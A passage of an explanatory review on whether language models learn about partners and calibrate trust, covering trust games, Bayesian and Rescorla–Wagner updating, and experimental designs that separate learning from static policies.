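# Social learning and trust calibration in language models: what would count as evidence, and what has been found

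## What social learning and trust calibration mean for a language model

Social learning is learning by observing or interacting with other agents. Trust calibration is relying on another agent as much as the evidence and the stakes warrant. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do either. In 2026 Hang, Ling and Liu had 100 people and three models play a 50-round trust game, in which a player repeatedly decides how much to entrust to a partner. The models hardly adjusted to the partner's conduct, and the researchers concluded that they "lacked mechanisms for social learning and trust calibration". Chen (2026) later found, in *Trust Between AI Agents*, that some models do adapt, and pay less often to check the work of a teammate who has proved reliable.

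Hang and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all older than the models in Chen's experiment, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Part of it also comes from the terms "social learning" and "trust", which each have several established meanings. A model can pass a test of one meaning and fail a test of another.

### What a deployed model can remember

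Developers make a language model by training a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input. Once the model is in public use, its weights ordinarily stay the same across all users and conversations. Its output then depends only on those weights, the text in its input window (the limited amount it can process at one time), and some randomness in the choice of each token.

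A chat with such a model seems continuous because software supplies the earlier part of it each time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its programming interface as stateless by default, meaning that a programmer has to send the whole conversation with every request. (An option now in beta stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but only until five minutes after the last request.) Anthropic also says that a programmer may insert replies that Claude never gave. Experimenters can therefore easily give a model a record of ten betrayals that never happened, in the same format as a record of real ones.

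A model's experience of other agents can therefore be stored in its input, in written notes or in its weights. Most experiments on trust test experience in the input. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) put a twenty-week log of two fictional forecasters into the prompt for every judgment. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) started each scenario with a new context window, then added the model's actions and the resulting feedback as the scenario went on. When such material changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, the change is in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. If a model ignores a partner's record in these experiments, forgetting can't be the reason, because the record was in the input throughout. Success in these experiments is also no evidence that the model would know the same partner in a later session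 without that text.

A record can outlast a session if software around the model saves some text as notes when the session ends and adds them to the input of the next one. Chen did this with a written summary that passed from game to game, and compared each model with a memoryless baseline, which is the same model doing the same task with nothing carried over. The learning is still in-context because the notes reach the model through the input window. But a summary is short, and later sessions have no access to whatever it leaves out.

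The weights hold more general experience. Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, describe pretraining, the long first phase of training on human text, as arguably a form of imitation, since the model learns to predict what people have written. On that view, every language model has learned from others on a vast scale before it interacts with its first partner. It has learned nothing about that particular partner, but it has a prior, an expectation of how partners tend to behave. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) represents this expectation as a probability distribution over how much a partner will give back. Its statistical model combines a Beta prior with binomial evidence, so the prior works like a set of imaginary earlier encounters.

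Two models can both learn well from experience and still treat the same partner quite differently early on, because they started with different expectations. Suppose one model starts as though it had already had ten encounters, eight of them good, and another as though only two of its ten had been good. Both then meet a partner who is reliable in five of the first ten rounds. The first model now estimates the partner's reliability at 65 per cent (13 good encounters out of 20), and the second at 35 per cent (7 out of 20). After a hundred rounds at the same rate, their estimates are 53 and 47 per cent.

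Further training can shift the prior. *Social Priors* (2026) compared prosocial and antisocial versions of a model and found that, without a record of the other player, the prosocial versions predicted they would get more money back in a trust game.

### Learning from others and learning about them

The term "social learning" has long been used in the study of animals. In a 1994 review, the psychologist Heyes used it for learning that depends in part on observing another animal, interacting with it or coming across its products. In asocial learning, an animal has only its own trials to go by. Octopuses are more likely to attack an object of a given colour if they have seen another octopus attack it. In an experiment with red-footed tortoises, all four that had watched a trained tortoise walk round a fence to reach food made the detour themselves, while all four that worked alone failed.

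Applied strictly, the definition of social learning excludes language models. In *What's Social About Social Learning?*, Heyes rules out learning through language or other symbols because the demonstrator intends to inform the observer, and language models learn nearly everything through language. Researchers who study people and machines have mostly dropped this restriction. Hillier and colleagues, for example, count instruction and feedback as social learning, and only this broader usage leaves anything to study in language models.

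Heyes's main argument, which bears more directly on the dispute, is that social and asocial learning rely on the same general mechanisms for detecting which events predict others. Her evidence is that species good at one kind tend to be good at the other, that individual finches and pigeons show the same pattern, and that even solitary animals such as the tortoise can learn by watching others. On her account, learning is distinctively social when attention and perception are tuned to other agents. Her case concerns animals and may not carry over to neural networks. If it does, a language model needs no special mechanism to learn socially. A general ability to learn from its input would be enough, provided the model applied it to what its partners do. Finding that one generation of models did not behave this way in one game does not show that they lack the means to do so.

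"Social learning" can mean learning from others or learning about them. Learning from others means taking over what they have found, such as where the food is or which answer is correct. Learning about others means finding out what they are like, and above all whom to rely on. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) concentrates on learning about another by observing their actions and rewards, but adds that the term could also cover learning from others about one's own rewards, as when a teacher marks an essay. Psychologists who run trust games usually mean learning about others. *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task* (Delattre, Dale-Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes social learning as the process by which people update their expectations of others, and adapt to them, over repeated interactions.

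Hang and colleagues base their claim on a trust game, so it concerns learning about partners. The game doesn't show whether the same models would learn a correct answer from a peer, meaning another agent whose answers they can see. Conversely, a model might adopt every answer its peers offer without learning which peers tend to be right.

People use both kinds of learning when someone gives them advice. In *Trusting and learning from others*, Hertz, Bell and Raihani (2021) ran an online experiment with 1,492 participants, who were more likely to follow advice straight away than to copy a choice they had only observed. Highly paranoid participants were less likely to follow advice. What participants learned from an adviser depended on what they thought of that adviser. A language model given information by several sources of uneven quality also has to work out how far to trust each one.

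### Trust as a costly choice

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on.

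Nobody can observe trust as an attitude in a language model, or be sure that the model has such an attitude. Experimental economists avoid this problem by inferring trust from choices in which the chooser gives something up. Chen openly adopts this approach and makes no claim about a model's internal beliefs. In this sense, trust is a willingness to depend on a partner at some risk, and reliance is the act of depending on the partner, by adopting its answer, delegating a task to it or leaving its work unchecked. Lee and See warned that treating trust as behaviour may confuse it with other influences on behaviour, such as workload or self-confidence. For example, a model that seldom checks its partner's work may trust the partner, or it may seldom check anything.

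Trust also needs to be distinguished from trustworthiness, and the trust game measures each separately. In the version Delattre and colleagues describe, an investor has ten points and may send any number of them to a trustee. The points sent are tripled, and the trustee decides how many to give back. If the investor sends seven, the trustee receives 21; if the trustee then returns nine, both finish with twelve. The amount the investor sends measures trust, and the share the trustee returns measures trustworthiness. Returning a fair share in every round as trustee is good behavior, but it isn't evidence that a model can tell a good partner from a bad one.

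Generosity is harder to separate out because it can produce the same transfer as trust. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* lists three influences on the amount an investor sends: attitude to risk, concern for other people, and beliefs about the partner's trustworthiness. The first two mostly set the investor's baseline, while the partner's conduct affects the amount by changing the investor's beliefs. One way to separate generosity from trust is the dictator game, in which the recipient can't send anything back, so the giver can't be betting on repayment. Another is to check whether transfers change with the partner's conduct. An investor who sends five points every round to fair and unfair partners alike may be generous, unconcerned about risk or just repeating the same choice, and the amount alone doesn't show which.

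Delattre and colleagues distinguish social learning, which is adaptation that builds up over rounds, from sensitivity to generosity, which is how strongly a player reacts to good or bad treatment. They add that most behaviour in such games probably mixes the two, so changes in behaviour need careful interpretation.

A model's own statements about trust are a poor substitute for measuring its behavior. In *Social Priors*, the antisocial versions had the lower scores on trust questionnaires, but they sent more money than the original model when they played without a record of the other player.

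### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in an automated system and the system's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed overtrust, which is trust that exceeds those capabilities. They did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust, which is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, when they refused to use automated controllers that would have helped them.

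They added two further properties. One is resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is poor when partners of very different quality receive about the same trust, even if that trust is well calibrated on average. For example, a model that estimates every partner's reliability at 70 per cent, in a population that averages 70 per cent, is right on average but cannot tell its best partner from its worst. The unvarying play that Hang and colleagues reported is primarily a failure of resolution. Whether those models also trusted too much or too little overall is a separate question.

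Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part or aspect of the trustee. Lee and See distinguished functional specificity (trusting one mode of an autopilot but not another) from temporal specificity (adjusting trust as capability changes). A model with several partners should also set its trust in each one separately, as Chen explicitly requires.

Guan's experiment illustrates trust that is specific to a task. One forecaster in the log had been right about the river in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. Five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes, such as the source of a fever, but hardly any more about spirits. Guan does not score this as an error, because nothing in the task determined which claims were true. It is often debatable how much a good record on one subject should increase trust on another.

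The right amount of reliance depends not only on capability but also on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model receives work from two partners. It loses 1 point for each piece it checks, and checking always reveals an error. It loses 10 points for each error it misses. The careful partner makes a mistake in 5 pieces out of 100 and the careless partner in 30. Without checks, the model loses an average of half a point per piece from the careful partner and 3 points from the careless one, so it loses the fewest points by checking only the careless partner's work.

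A model that checks the careful partner half the time and the careless partner every time has clearly responded to the evidence, but it still trusts the careful partner too little. It loses 0.75 points per piece when it could lose 0.5. A model that never checks the careful partner and checks the careless one a third of the time has also responded to the evidence, but it loses about 2.3 points per piece, when it could lose 1, because it trusts the careless partner too much. If the penalty for an error rose to 100 points and the partners stayed the same, the model should check both.

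Real models make this kind of mistake. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a model chooses a contract for a partner. The model minimizes expected cost by keeping the basic contract after the partner succeeds and, after a failure, switching to one that gives the partner an incentive to perform. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the incentive contract after a success and a still more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both models responded to the evidence but bought more protection than they needed each time.

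*Social Priors* reports an error in the other direction. With $10 to invest, its prosocial versions sent nothing to a partner whose record showed three exploitative exchanges, but sent $4.30 when the record showed ten.

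## How to tell learning from a static policy

A language model's weights stay fixed in use, so it always computes the same function from input text to next-token probabilities. It can still behave as a learner if its input includes a partner's record and it makes different choices for different records. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) credits Cotter, Conwell and Younger with the concept of this "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and cites a network that Hochreiter and colleagues trained in 2001 to fit new data from examples in its input. It adds that nobody should find in-context learning in language models surprising. Predicting text gives constant practice in it, because each new token shows how good the last prediction was.

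So the question is which function a model computes, and in particular which features of a partner's record change its choices.

### Four ways to treat a partner's record

Suppose a model receives one piece of work from the same partner in every round. It can check the piece, which loses 1 point and always reveals an error, or accept it unchecked, which loses 10 points if the piece is wrong. The model is not told how reliable the partner is, but after each round it is told whether the piece was right, even if it did not check.

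Under a static policy, the partner's past makes no difference to what the model does:

P(action | history, task) = P(action | task)

Under a static policy, the probability that a model checks, given the history and the task, is the same as the probability given the task alone. A model has a static policy if it checks everything, checks nothing, or decides by a coin toss. A model that checks for five rounds and then stops also has one, if the round number counts as part of the task, because it would do the same with any partner. Its behavior would look like growing trust to an observer who saw only one game.

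A reactive rule responds to recent events, for example by checking a piece of work whenever the previous one was wrong and accepting it whenever the previous one was right. With a partner who is right 95 per cent of the time, a model following this rule loses about 0.53 points per round on average, close to the 0.5 it would lose by never checking. With a partner who is right 70 per cent of the time, it loses 2.4 points per round, whereas it would lose only 1 by checking everything. The loss is larger because seven rounds in ten follow a success, and the model accepts the partner's work without checking in all of them.

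A reliability estimate draws on the whole record. Suppose that, before it has any evidence, the model treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the probability that the next piece will be right is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

This prior counts as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

The highest grade requires a model to act well on its estimate of a partner's reliability. Accepting a piece unchecked carries an average loss of 10 × (1 − reliability), and a check carries a loss of 1, so checking is the better choice for the current round when estimated reliability is below 0.9. A model can estimate well and still choose badly, for instance by checking a partner it rightly rates at 0.97.

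Some experiments try to measure the estimate and its use separately. Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities of a partner's possible states in 24 scenarios, so the models only had to choose an action. Guan asked models how many forecasts each forecaster had got right and, separately, which forecaster they would consult. GPT-5 estimated on average that the better forecaster had got 14.25 forecasts right, when the true number was 18, but like the other five models it chose that forecaster in at least 96 per cent of trials. A rough count is enough to pick the better of two sources whose records differ that much, but it may not be enough to decide when to stop checking one of them.

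### Why recovery can be slower than formation

With no failures, the estimate reaches 0.9 after 8 successes (9/10), and from then on checking is no longer worthwhile in the current round. With one failure, it takes 17 successes (18/20). Each failure adds nine to the number required.

A partner who fails in the first round therefore needs about twice as long to earn the model's trust as one with a clean record. If the failure comes after eight successes, the estimate drops from 0.9 to 0.82, and the partner needs nine more successes to bring it back, one more than it first needed to earn trust. The formula gives failures and successes the same weight, and a failure moves the estimate further only because the estimate was already high. After eight successes, a failure lowers it by about 0.08, while another success raises it by about 0.01.

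Chen found that models took longer to regain trust in a teammate that had failed than to form trust in a reliable one, and compared this with the human tendency to weigh bad impressions more heavily than good ones. Slower recovery alone doesn't support that comparison, since an unbiased learner would show it too. To demonstrate a bias, an experimenter would have to show that failures lower a model's trust more than they would if it weighed successes and failures equally.

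Chen has better evidence that the models were not simply counting. Two failures in a row caused more lasting suspicion than two failures several games apart, most clearly in the two Claude models. After nine good games and two bad ones, the formula gives 10/13 in either case, though its earlier estimates are slightly lower when both failures come at the start. This doesn't prove that the models were irrational. A learner that expects partners to have bad spells would reasonably treat two errors in a row as the start of one, although a long run of good games should then persuade it that the spell is over.

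### What a check is worth

The threshold of 0.9 comes from a calculation for a single round, and it leaves out the value of the information gained by checking. In the example so far, the model found out whether each piece was right even if it had not checked. Often the model can find out only by checking, which gives it another reason to check, because the result can inform its decisions in later rounds.

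When a partner has nine successes and no failures, the model loses 0.91 points on average by accepting the next piece and 1 point by checking it, so it should accept if this is the only round. If two more rounds will follow and the model learns its losses only at the end, it should check now. The expected loss over the three rounds is then 2.70 points, compared with 2.73 for accepting. Checking gives the lower total because, if it reveals an error, the model will also check the next two pieces instead of continuing to accept work that is riskier than it thought.

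A model that keeps checking after the eighth success is therefore not necessarily overcautious, because what it learns may improve its later choices. Checking has no such benefit when no result could change a later choice. After 100 successes, for example, one error would lower the estimate only to 0.98, so a check with a few rounds left wastes a point. Chu and Huang account for both cases by scoring each action on its expected loss over the rest of the interaction.

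If checks are a model's only source of evidence about a partner, a model that stops checking also stops learning. Its estimate of the partner's reliability stays the same even if the partner gets worse. A run of trials without checks could therefore come from justified trust or from a static policy of never checking.

### Comparing one history with another

Chen's memoryless baseline controls for a model's fixed level of caution, which would be the same with or without notes from earlier games. If the model behaves differently in the two conditions, something in the notes must have caused the difference, but it need not have been the partner's record. The model may have noted that checks use a lot of resources, become better at the puzzles, or treated its own summary as an instruction to stop checking.

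Chen considers each of these explanations. Chen answers the first by pointing out that a model that had only learned to save money would check less regardless of what the teammate had done, whereas the models behaved differently with a reliable teammate than with one that had failed. This answer is sound, but it depends on comparing behavior across teammates with different records. A comparison with the memoryless baseline alone could not have supported it.

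A stricter version of that comparison holds everything in the history constant except the partner's record. Chu and Huang built 36 pairs of histories in which the model's own earlier actions were identical, but the evidence or the process that produced it differed. Each model made one decision per history, each in a separate context. If the decisions within a pair differ, the model does not have a static policy, and neither practice nor the number of rounds can explain the difference. In five of the pairs, the best action is the same for both histories, which helps identify a model that changes its action whenever the evidence changes.

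A reactive rule can pass this test if the two histories end differently, so it is better to compare histories that end alike. Suppose one partner has succeeded in all 20 rounds, and another has failed only in rounds 5, 10 and 15. The formula gives the first partner 0.95 and the second 0.82. A model that uses it accepts the first partner's work and checks the second's, while a model that looks only at the last round accepts both.

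Shuffling works on the same principle. If an experimenter changes only the order of the successes and failures, the formula gives the same answer, while a rule based on the last outcome gives a different one whenever the last outcome changes. Statisticians call a series of outcomes exchangeable when their order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests a necessary condition of this, the martingale property, which means that a forecaster's next estimate should, on average, equal its current one. The formula has this property. After eight successes and no failures, for example, its estimate is 0.9. This gives a 90 per cent chance that the estimate will rise to 0.909 and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.818, and the weighted average of the two is still 0.9.

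Language models generally don't satisfy such conditions, and *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that they cannot be exact Bayesian predictors on exchangeable data. This rules out only that ideal form of learning. Language models could still be learning approximately, or in a way that gives extra weight to recent events.

Sensitivity to order may be correct if partners can change, for example because someone repairs or breaks their software. Suppose one partner fails three times and then succeeds nine times, and another succeeds nine times and then fails three times. The formula gives both 0.71, but if partners can change, the first is more likely to succeed next time. A learner can allow for change by giving older evidence less weight. If it starts at 0.5 and moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way towards each new outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a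 failure), it finishes at 0.97 for the first partner and 0.34 for the second. Order effects are therefore hard to interpret unless the model has been told whether its partner can change. An experimenter could say in one condition that the partner's reliability is fixed and in another that it may shift, then check whether order affects the model's trust only in the second.

Varying the amount of evidence is less ambiguous. A partner with 4 successes out of 4 and a partner with 40 out of 40 have the same success rate and the same last outcome. The formula gives them 0.83 and 0.98, so only the first is worth checking. A model that relies only on the last outcome or the success rate treats them the same.

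The size of the change matters as well as its direction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how far a model's probabilities moved after a piece of evidence with how far they should have moved, given the probability the model gave that evidence under each hypothesis. Perfect updating would give a slope of 1. Ten models from five families had slopes between about 0.3 and 0.5, and their probabilities moved in the right direction 64 to 76 per cent of the time. These were small models with no training beyond text prediction, and the propositions concerned things like a speaker's favourite novelist, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model treats a partner. But the same method could be used to show that a model learns from a partner's record and learns too little.

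### Changing the partner

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, formally distinguish an agent whose answer depends only on the question and its peers' current answers from one whose answer also depends on what those peers did before. To test for the difference, they gave a model one peer that had been right in all five earlier rounds and another that had been wrong in all five, then swapped their roles so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that trusts the record should adopt that answer, so a fall in accuracy is the sign of trust. The small models that Zhou and colleagues had trained mostly lost little accuracy, which suggests that these models had hardly used the record.

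Steady accuracy could also mean that a model solves the problems without help. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ran a version in which both peers were wrong. Accuracy collapsed, so the models did depend on what their peers told them. However, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong, so a model that copied whoever was right last time would have behaved exactly like one that had estimated both peers' reliability. Mixed records, such as those of Guan's two forecasters, distinguish these two strategies better. Guan also switched the forecasters' names between the two records and printed the log in two orders, to control for any bias toward one name or toward whatever came first.

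A plain count adapts slowly when a partner's behavior changes. If a partner fails 20 times and then someone repairs it, the formula needs 188 successes to reach 0.9. A better learner infers that something has changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task that tests for this. In each trial, a person or a model saw one of four invented words, chose left or right, and won $25 or $5 for a correct choice. Occasionally, the correct response to every word reversed without warning. A learner that memorizes each word separately has to relearn all four, while one that infers a hidden switch can change all its answers after the first unexpected result.

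The same design would suit a teammate who does four kinds of job. After a bad update that affects all four, a model that has inferred what happened will trust the teammate less on every kind of job as soon as one goes wrong. But speed alone proves little, because a rule that distrusts anyone after a single failure adapts to a reversal faster than any careful estimate. Testing with a stable partner who makes occasional mistakes exposes such a rule, because it overreacts to each one.

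Introducing a new partner tests whether the model's trust is specific to the partner. After 20 successes from one partner, the formula gives 0.95 for that partner and 0.5 for a stranger. A model that accepts the stranger's work unchecked may have learned only that checking is a waste of money in this game. Some carry-over is reasonable, though, because a model that has met ten reliable partners in a row should expect the eleventh to be reliable too. The test is clearer if the model has already met both good and bad partners, since its experience then gives it no reason to expect the stranger to be either.

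### Tasks that reward learning

On some tasks, a model can score well without learning. Suppose its partner is equally likely to be a careful one, right 95 per cent of the time, or a careless one, right 70 per cent of the time. The best fixed plan is to check everything, which loses 1 point per round. A model that learns which partner it has can stop checking the careful one, and its average loss falls towards 0.75. The reactive rule from earlier does worse than the fixed plan, losing 1.46 on average. If the two partners are instead right 95 and 92 per cent of the time, never checking is best with both, so a model can get the best possible score without learning which partner it has.

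Before testing any model, Chu and Huang calculated how much better the best plan that uses feedback does than the best fixed sequence of actions in each of their scenarios. The plan that uses feedback did better in 277 of the 324 scenarios. A model that consistently beats the best fixed sequence in those scenarios can't have a static policy, but its score alone doesn't show what kind of learning it used.

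### "Only" Bayesian updating or pattern matching

A sceptic could accept these tests and still say that a model which passes them is only doing Bayesian updating. Chen replies that updating on a partner's record and acting on the result is trust, in the behavioural sense that the experiment measures. This seems right, because the formula in the checking example is also Bayesian updating, and a manager who used it to decide whose work to inspect would be learning about her staff. The objection does count against stronger claims, such as the claim that a model has a feeling of trust.

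"Only pattern matching" could mean two things. It may mean that a model repeats stories from its training text in which betrayed people become suspicious. If so, the model should choose badly when the best action doesn't fit the story, such as when a partner has just failed but checking would lose the model more than any error could. Experiments can test this prediction. The phrase may instead mean that the model detects a regularity in the partner's record and acts on it, in which case it describes learning rather than an alternative to it.

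Real trust need not involve reasoning about who has been right before, although sceptics may also expect it to. Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) show this in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*. They took the probabilities that 376 people had given to 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and made each person into a simulated agent that always gave that person's answers. Each agent had an urn that initially held one ball for every agent, including itself. In each round, the agent picked a claim at random and drew a ball to decide whom to consult. The truth was then revealed, and the agent added a ball for the informant if the informant's probability had been closer to the truth than its own, and otherwise added one for itself.

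No agent looked up a past score or thought about anyone's reliability, but after 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the number of times others had consulted an agent correlated at about 0.81 with the share of claims that agent judged correctly. When all the agents drew from one pooled urn, which works like a public reputation, the community identified its best members faster.

The urn is a tally of successes, so an agent's choice depends on its whole history, which makes the mechanism more than a reactive rule. The tally serves as a crude reliability estimate, although no agent calculates one. The mechanism is inefficient because balls are never removed. Informants who were once lucky stay in the urn, and 376 of its final 1,376 balls are the ones it started with. The simulation also makes learning easier by revealing the truth after every consultation, without any penalty to the agent.

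A language model might likewise learn to rely on the right partners without writing about their records, so the absence of such reasoning from its output is no evidence against learning. Chen's agents cited a teammate's reliable play as their reason to stop checking, but such statements are only weak evidence of learning, because a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

### Fitting learning rates to choices

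Researchers who want more than a yes or no can estimate how fast a participant learns. They usually start from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which *V* is the participant's current expectation of a partner, the outcome is 1 or 0, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1:

new *V* = old *V* + α × (outcome − old *V*)

The fading estimate described above is this rule with α = 0.3. The counting formula is the same rule with a rate that shrinks from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/11 for the ninth. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalence of this kind for a two-option gambling task, so in such cases it makes little sense to ask whether someone is a Bayesian or a simple error-corrector.

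A second equation turns expectations into choices. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × *V*), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the participant chooses the option with the higher value. When β is zero, choices are random. Many versions also use two learning rates, one for outcomes better than expected (the positive rate) and one for outcomes worse than expected (the negative rate). *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets a higher negative rate as greater sensitivity to losses. If a participant expects a partner to honor their trust with probability 0.8 and the partner does not, a negative rate of 0.5 lowers the expectation to 0.4, while a rate of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.72.

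Researchers cannot observe *V* or α directly. They try different values for the rates, run the participant's history through the equations, and calculate the probability of each choice the participant made. The best values are those that make the whole series of choices most probable. Ostwald and colleagues test this procedure on simulated data, where they know the rates and the type of learner that produced the choices, to see whether it recovers both.

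Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, used this method on a trust game. Their 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled human and some labelled AI. A program controlled every trustee and returned the investment with a probability of 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Participants invested about equally in both kinds at first, but invested more often in the AI as the rounds went on. The model that fitted best had four parameters: an initial expectation, a positive learning rate, a negative learning rate and a temperature. The initial expectation and the positive rate did not differ between humans and AI. The negative rate was lower for AI, so participants lowered their expectations less when an AI failed to return the investment than when a human did. The average amounts invested would not have shown whether participants trusted AI more from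 the start or lost trust in it more slowly.

The same equations fit the choices of language models. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that a language model and human participants both reacted more strongly to outcomes that were better than expected than to outcomes that were worse, whereas the opposite bias would make trust slow to recover.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose 100 times between two planets, each with a 25 per cent chance of gold. At the least random settings, the models chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. The preferred planet was not always the same across runs, although any one of these runs looks like the result of a static policy. Under some settings, DeepSeek's choices were split almost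 evenly across runs. Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, and a very high inverse temperature, which together led the models to keep choosing a planet that had paid out early.

Their fit leaves some doubt about that explanation, because they capped the inverse temperature at 5 and the estimates are at or near the cap. If gold counts as 1 and nothing as 0, a planet with a value of 0.25 would be chosen over a planet with a value of zero only 78 per cent of the time at that setting, so something else must have made the choices so rigid. A tendency to repeat earlier choices is an obvious candidate, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding one to the model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) shows how easily repetition can be mistaken for learning. In a task where the better option sometimes changes, a model that picked an option at random and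 mostly stuck to it still predicted choices reasonably well, although it never learns anything. Since a good fit is not enough to show learning, researchers should also run the fitted model on the task and check whether it switches when a learner would.

The same ambiguity affects the 2026 trust game that started the dispute. A model that sends about the same amount for 50 rounds may not be responding to its partner at all, or it may have adjusted to the first few rounds and then stopped. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the amounts it sends to partners who behave differently in the early rounds.

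### Tests and the explanations they exclude

No single test excludes every rival explanation, and several exclude one only if the result goes a particular way.

| Test | Informative result | What it excludes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | The model behaves differently when it has notes from earlier games | Natural caution as the cause of the difference | Practice, learning that checks are expensive, a reactive rule |
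| Histories alike except for the partner's record | Choices differ between the histories | Any static policy, including a fixed schedule; practice; general cost-cutting | A reactive rule, if the histories end differently |
| Same outcomes in a different order | Choices stay the same | A rule based on the last outcome | A static policy, unless another test has excluded it |
| Swapped identities | The model follows the peer with the good record into error | Judging by the current answers alone | Copying whoever was right last time |
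| Same success rate, more evidence | The model relies more on the longer record | Rules that use only the last outcome or the percentage | Updates that are too small or too large |
| A partner who changes | Trust follows the change | A static policy; a count in which old evidence never fades, if trust returns quickly | A rule based on the last outcome |
| A new partner | Trust in the old partner does not carry over in full | A general loss of caution | A separate reactive rule for each partner |
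| A task in which feedback is valuable | The model beats the best fixed plan | Any static policy | Several kinds of learning |

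## Repeated trust games

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995 as an experiment on people. The sender (or investor) and the receiver (or trustee) do not know each other and start with $10 each. If the sender sends $6, the experimenter triples it to $18. The sender then finishes with $13 if the receiver returns $9, or $4 if the receiver keeps everything.

If *X* is the amount sent and *f* is the share of the tripled money that comes back, the sender finishes with

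10 − *X* + 3*fX* = 10 + (3*f* − 1)*X*

Each dollar sent makes a profit if *f* is above one third and a loss if it is below. A sender who cares only about expected money should therefore send all $10 or nothing. That sender should send all $10 whether the receiver returns 40 per cent or 90 per cent.

In theory, a purely selfish receiver would keep everything, so a purely selfish sender sends nothing. Repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't change this, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. People mostly don't play this way. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, put the typical human transfer at about half the endowment, which earns more than the theory predicts.

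A sender who meets a receiver only once has to rely on a prior, which *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* uses the trust game to measure. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each return is evidence about the receiver, but the sender has to risk money to get it. A sender who sends nothing gets nothing back whether the receiver is honest or dishonest, so it never finds out which. Distrust therefore stops the sender from learning in the trust game, whereas in the checking example it was the trusting model that stopped learning.

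A small test is cheap, though. Suppose the game has ten rounds and the receiver always returns half. A sender who risks $1 in the first round gets $1.50 back, and can then earn an extra $5 in each of the other nine rounds by sending everything. If the receiver instead keeps everything, the sender loses $1 on the test.

### Fifty rounds with older models

In Hang and colleagues' 50-round game, people adjusted to how trustworthy their partner was and reacted about as strongly to unexpected gains as to violations. Each of the three models had its own way of playing and barely changed it.

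A preprint with a similar design, *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, paired people and ChatGPT-3.5 with partners of high or low trustworthiness, some described as human and some as AI. Over 50 rounds, people came to invest more in the trustworthy partners and less in the others. ChatGPT-3.5 did not distinguish between the two kinds, and preferred partners labelled human regardless of how they behaved. People adapted even when they had a different partner every round, so they must have been learning about partners in general as well as particular ones.

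Both results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the models' input included the earlier rounds. If each round was a fresh request containing just the rules and the partner's label, no model could have adapted. ChatGPT-3.5's preference for humans would then be expected, since the label was the only information it had about its partner. If the input did include the earlier rounds, the finding is much more serious, because the models had 49 results by the last round and made little use of them. The exact text that a model received in round 30 would settle the matter, and any replication should publish it.

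Constant transfers may not be a mistake, even when the model can see the full record. Suppose the untrustworthy partner returns 40 per cent of the tripled money and the trustworthy one returns 80 per cent. Sending $10 every time is then the most profitable plan with both. People who send less to the first partner will earn less, although they will seem better at judging whom to trust. This reasoning doesn't justify sending everybody $5, or continuing to send money to a partner who returns less than a third of the tripled amount.

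### The effect of one word in the instructions

Li and colleagues had models play ten rounds as sender against a program that always returned a fixed share of the tripled money (nothing, half or all). They cleared the conversation before each round, then told the model that the receiver was the same, how many rounds remained, and how much it had sent and received on average so far. They also varied one word of the instructions, which called the model a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant.

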